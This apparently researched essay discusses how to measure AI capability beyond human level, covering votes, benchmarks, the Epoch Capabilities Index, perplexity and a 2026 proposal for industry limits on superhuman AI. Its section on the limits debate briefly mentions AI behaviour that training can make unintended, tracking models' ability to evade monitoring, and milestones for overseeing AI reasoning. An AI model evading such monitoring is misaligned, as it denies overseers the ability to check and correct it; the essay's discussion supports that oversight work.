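The low contradiction rate for strong models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, since two models with the same wrong answer don't contradict each other. Consistency also doesn't prove skill, because a forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance will never contradict itself on a question and its opposite. These checks are better for finding errors in a model that seems superhuman than for measuring how far it surpasses people.

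### Votes

Testers often can't point to an error in an essay, a plan or a piece of advice, so they use votes instead. LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, shows people two answers to their question and turns their choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Models can vote instead of people. Voters find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) chose paired contests because scores from 1 to 10 for complex plans tend to be inconsistent.

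Model judges are known to favour longer answers and to be influenced by which answer comes first. Han and colleagues add that judges may prefer models from their own family or respond to hidden signals. Testers can cancel the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better, so a statistical adjustment may also remove credit for real quality.

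Such biases matter more as the work gets harder to judge. If model A always gives the better answer and model B always gives the longer one, voters choose A when they can tell which answer is better and B when they can't.

| Share of answers that voters can judge | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|
| 80% | +241 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −241 |

A's work is equally superior in all three rows. More votes would only make the wrong rating more precise.

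Real rankings based on votes have not reached this extreme, but they measure something different from tests with fixed answers. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that many methods for turning preferences into rankings make restrictive assumptions or give no valid margin of error. Votes are still the right measure of which answers people like, but they become a poor measure of quality once the voters are less able than the models.

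### When better work looks like a mistake

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this problem goes well beyond votes. In 1970, grandmasters could have rated chess programs by grading their moves. This would have worked for decades, until programs began to find good moves that grandmasters thought were bad. Chess programs could still be rated after that because they could play each other. Most work offers no such contest, so testers compare AI with human experts and count every disagreement as an error.

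If experts have labelled 5% of a set of scans wrongly, a perfect AI scores 95% against their labels, and an AI that copies their mistakes scores 100%. In Manheim's example, a system detects a cancer that no radiologist can see. The test counts this as a false alarm, and the system gets credit only if someone checks what happened to the patient a year later.

The problem is worse in medical treatment, because doctors may reject a recommendation that looks dangerous, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked. It is milder in driving, where accident counts can show that a driverless car is safer than a person. But they can't show whether the car could also drive safely at twice the speed limit as long as it has to obey that limit.

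The main reply is that checking can be easier than solving, and Marro and colleagues' results support this for mathematics. But their method depends on someone being able to demonstrate an error from a small part of the answer. It is better at exposing bad answers than at defending good ones that look bad. For example, a doctor who objects to an unusual but correct prescription can cite a real guideline, and a referee who knows only the guideline will uphold the objection.

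Measured outcomes are a better reply in medicine. A randomised trial can show that patients live longer on the AI's treatment even if no doctor understands why, as long as an ethics board approves the trial. The same approach works wherever results arrive soon enough and testers can compare many similar cases. It doesn't help much with a 20-year research strategy or a single foreign policy decision, and Manheim is probably right about those.

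Mathematics is the most favourable case, and Manheim makes an exception for it. A computer can confirm a proof that no person could have found or can follow, so theorem-proving systems can be ranked even beyond the level of the best mathematicians, as long as some solve problems that others don't. But the checker only accepts or rejects proofs. People or votes must still decide which of two valid proofs is more illuminating and whether the theorem was worth proving.

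## Can a reference model or a compute scale serve as the yardstick?

A fixed engine makes a good yardstick in games because testers can raise its computing budget until it matches players far stronger than the best human. Nothing works as well for language models. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring them by how well they predict text, but by 2022 even small models predicted text better than people did, even though people were still better at most work.

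### One engine with a growing budget

A player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. To avoid this, testers could choose one version of one engine as their reference model and describe every player by how many positions per move the engine must search to break even with them. On Meloni's rating scale, the best human breaks even with Stockfish 13 at about 32,000 positions per move. A program that broke even with Stockfish 13 at 32 million positions would be ten doublings higher.

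This scale would require human players only at the lower end, where their games are close, and programs could play at the upper end. Anyone with a copy of the engine could repeat the measurement years later.

However, each doubling adds less strength than the one before, so the doublings are not equal steps. The scale also ends where more search stops helping. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study of how measures of AI performance grow with computing power, points out that ratings in the games Jones studied eventually level off as search increases. A player above that level has no break-even budget, so testers would need a stronger engine and enough games to link its scale to the original one.

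Giving one language model more and more attempts runs into a similar limit. If a model gets k attempts at each problem and a checker recognises correct answers, its success rate often follows

success rate ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative. With the invented values a = −1.6 and b = −0.3, the model solves 20% of the problems in one attempt, 67% in 100 attempts and 90% in 10,000. Reaching 99% takes about 22 million.

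### Effective compute

Varying the computing power used for training gives a longer scale. Researchers fix a training recipe, train models of several sizes with it and plot their performance against compute. They can then estimate how much compute the same recipe would need to match a new system, which is called the new system's effective compute. Dividing this by the compute used to train the new system gives its compute-equivalent gain.

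Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open-weight Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing operations. Magic's model took roughly half as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, so DeepSeek's must have taken about 25 times as much as GPT-3. Measured against DeepSeek's recipe, Magic's model has an effective compute of 25 GPT-3s and a compute-equivalent gain of 50.

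The gain of 50 applies to one pair of models and to the tests on which they were equal. Fogelson and colleagues note that many training improvements help large models more than small ones, so the gain could be quite different for models of another size.

Raw compute would be simpler to measure, but it doesn't capture these improvements. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some of these models were the best in the world when they were released.

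### Benchmarks as opponents

To place a new system on a compute scale, researchers need a measure of performance that covers weak and strong models alike. A single benchmark rarely does, because models soon score near 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, joins about 50 benchmarks into one scale by treating them much as the Elo system treats opponents. Model m's expected score on benchmark b is

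score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b·(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Anthropic uses its own version, which adds internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that version, explains that any subset of the benchmarks is enough to estimate a model's capability.

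An Elo list needs only one anchor because a 400-point gap always means odds of ten to one. The ECI needs two because α differs between benchmarks, so a point doesn't correspond to fixed odds. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the zero of the scale and the size of a point.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
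| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, which lists 169 as the previous record. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from o1-mini's score gives about 167 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of that trend.

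Benchmarks that have become too easy add almost nothing to such comparisons. Suppose α is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 169 and 174. On a benchmark of difficulty 165, they score 60% and 71%. On one of difficulty 130, they score 98.0% and 98.8%, and a few wrong answers in the marking key could hide the difference. A one-sided chess match loses information in the same way, and a harder benchmark fixes the problem as a stronger opponent would in chess.

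But replacing the benchmarks can change what the index measures. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, shortly before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Many of the benchmarks introduced since then test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models, so some of the acceleration could come from the new tests. Epoch AI also compared four measures of progress, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. However, WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may put reasoning models at a disadvantage.

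In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that only OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. The new benchmarks are therefore a less likely cause, since they would presumably have affected both companies at about the same time.

A high ECI doesn't guarantee good work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test of six models on the group's own office tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

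### Perplexity

A developer can also measure a model without setting it any tasks. A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It then practises solving problems in reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for good results. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_n, then

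log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n)/n.

Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Here it is 2.15, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token to which it assigns probability p can be stored in log₂(1/p) bits. A loss of 0.77 nats therefore corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what makes AI capable comes from training better compressors. The essay made public a record that the company had kept private since at least 2019.

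OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes staff who call this code a very good test because they know it is not on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the right token.

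| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

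### How fast is the loss falling?

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

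AI may be speeding up its own development, but the steep fall also has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use. If so, the fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last.

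Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that there is little test data. But that change came long before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall.

Converting the fall in loss into effective compute would be useful, but the result depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows. Some of it is, because even a perfect model couldn't guess every name a programmer will choose. Fogelson and colleagues cite a scaling law under which halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much training compute. If this law holds for OpenAI's code and the unavoidable loss is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 3 times the compute. If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, the same fall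 is equivalent to about 19 times the compute.

### The proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Pachocki suggested the yardstick. The essay also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

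Pachocki had suggested basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". No company would cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as having a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of the ECI.

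| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much extra pretraining compute would match the gain from reinforcement learning. The staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say that each whole version number of GPT stood for about 100 times as much compute, so half a version stood for about ten times. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, that tenfold increase added 10 points, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would equal about 160 times the pretraining compute. One pair of models is a weak basis for such a conversion, and OpenAI hasn't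 published how much compute either took, but the gain was clearly too large to leave out of a safety limit.

Kaplan also expects companies to get around a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

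Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, which narrows the disagreement. Comparing companies is the harder problem, because each one measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that their tokens differ too. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of ¼. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39 per token. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of ½, its loss is 0.69 per token, half as much for an equally good prediction. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models first.

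Measuring bits per character on a shared text would solve the problem of tokens. But companies could train on a text they had seen, so an outside organisation would have to keep it secret and run the tests. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

### Where people fall on the perplexity scale

A limit on how far AI may exceed people requires a scale that can measure both. Perplexity is one such scale, but people rank surprisingly low on it. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of web texts and, in a second experiment, to judge how likely different tokens were. People did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at both tasks.

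AI therefore passed the human ceiling in prediction while it was still far behind people at programming, research and medicine. If the result also holds for program code, every model on OpenAI's graph is superhuman by this measure, including GPT-3.5. The losses of people and models alone could not have shown when AI would overtake people at anything else.

The comparison may also be unfair to people, who rarely have to put a probability on the next fragment of a word, while a model is trained to do this trillions of times. Testers could give people odds, such as an hour per token or access to a library, and look for the point where they match the model, but this would show only how much help people need to predict text.

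OpenAI and its competitors could still set a limit at a loss of, say, 0.70, if they justified it by what earlier models could do as their loss fell. The limit would then be relative to those models, not to people. Even this is difficult because, as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its graph, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The same progress in different units

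Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year. Bradley–Terry strength is the same measure without the logarithm, so it multiplies by 1.78 each year. We could also describe the improvement by the program's expected score against its original version.

| Year | Elo gain | Bradley–Terry strength | Score against the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
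| 6 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

Progress looks steady in Elo points, accelerating in Bradley–Terry strength and nearly complete in the last column. All three descriptions are correct, so the shape of a curve alone is weak evidence of whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Time horizons raise the same question. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon grew by more hours than in all earlier AI progress combined, but by only about one and a quarter doublings. Fogelson and colleagues describe how small improvements can produce a long horizon. If a model fails each step of a task with a small probability ε, it completes the task half the time when the task has about 0.69/ε steps. At an error rate of 1% that is 69 steps, and at 0.5% it is 138. Someone who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the change, but someone who delegates whole projects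 could delegate projects twice as long.

Whether a weaker system appears to catch up can depend on the unit. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, but it may never close in Bradley–Terry strength. Both outcomes occur in chess, where a cheap phone now beats the world champion as reliably as the best engine does but still loses to that engine. The right unit depends on whether the user needs to beat people or other engines.

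A change of units is less likely to hide a sudden change of speed than a gradual one. If the loss starts falling seven times as fast in February 2026, then perplexity, or any other smooth function of the loss, also starts changing seven times as fast at that moment. A METR research note of 5 December reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. The choice of units can't explain this, so either something other than pretraining affected the indexes or one of the measurements is wrong.

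According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly by using long answers better, while their loss barely changed, and its recent ones mainly through pretraining. The indexes could then have risen steadily throughout. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.
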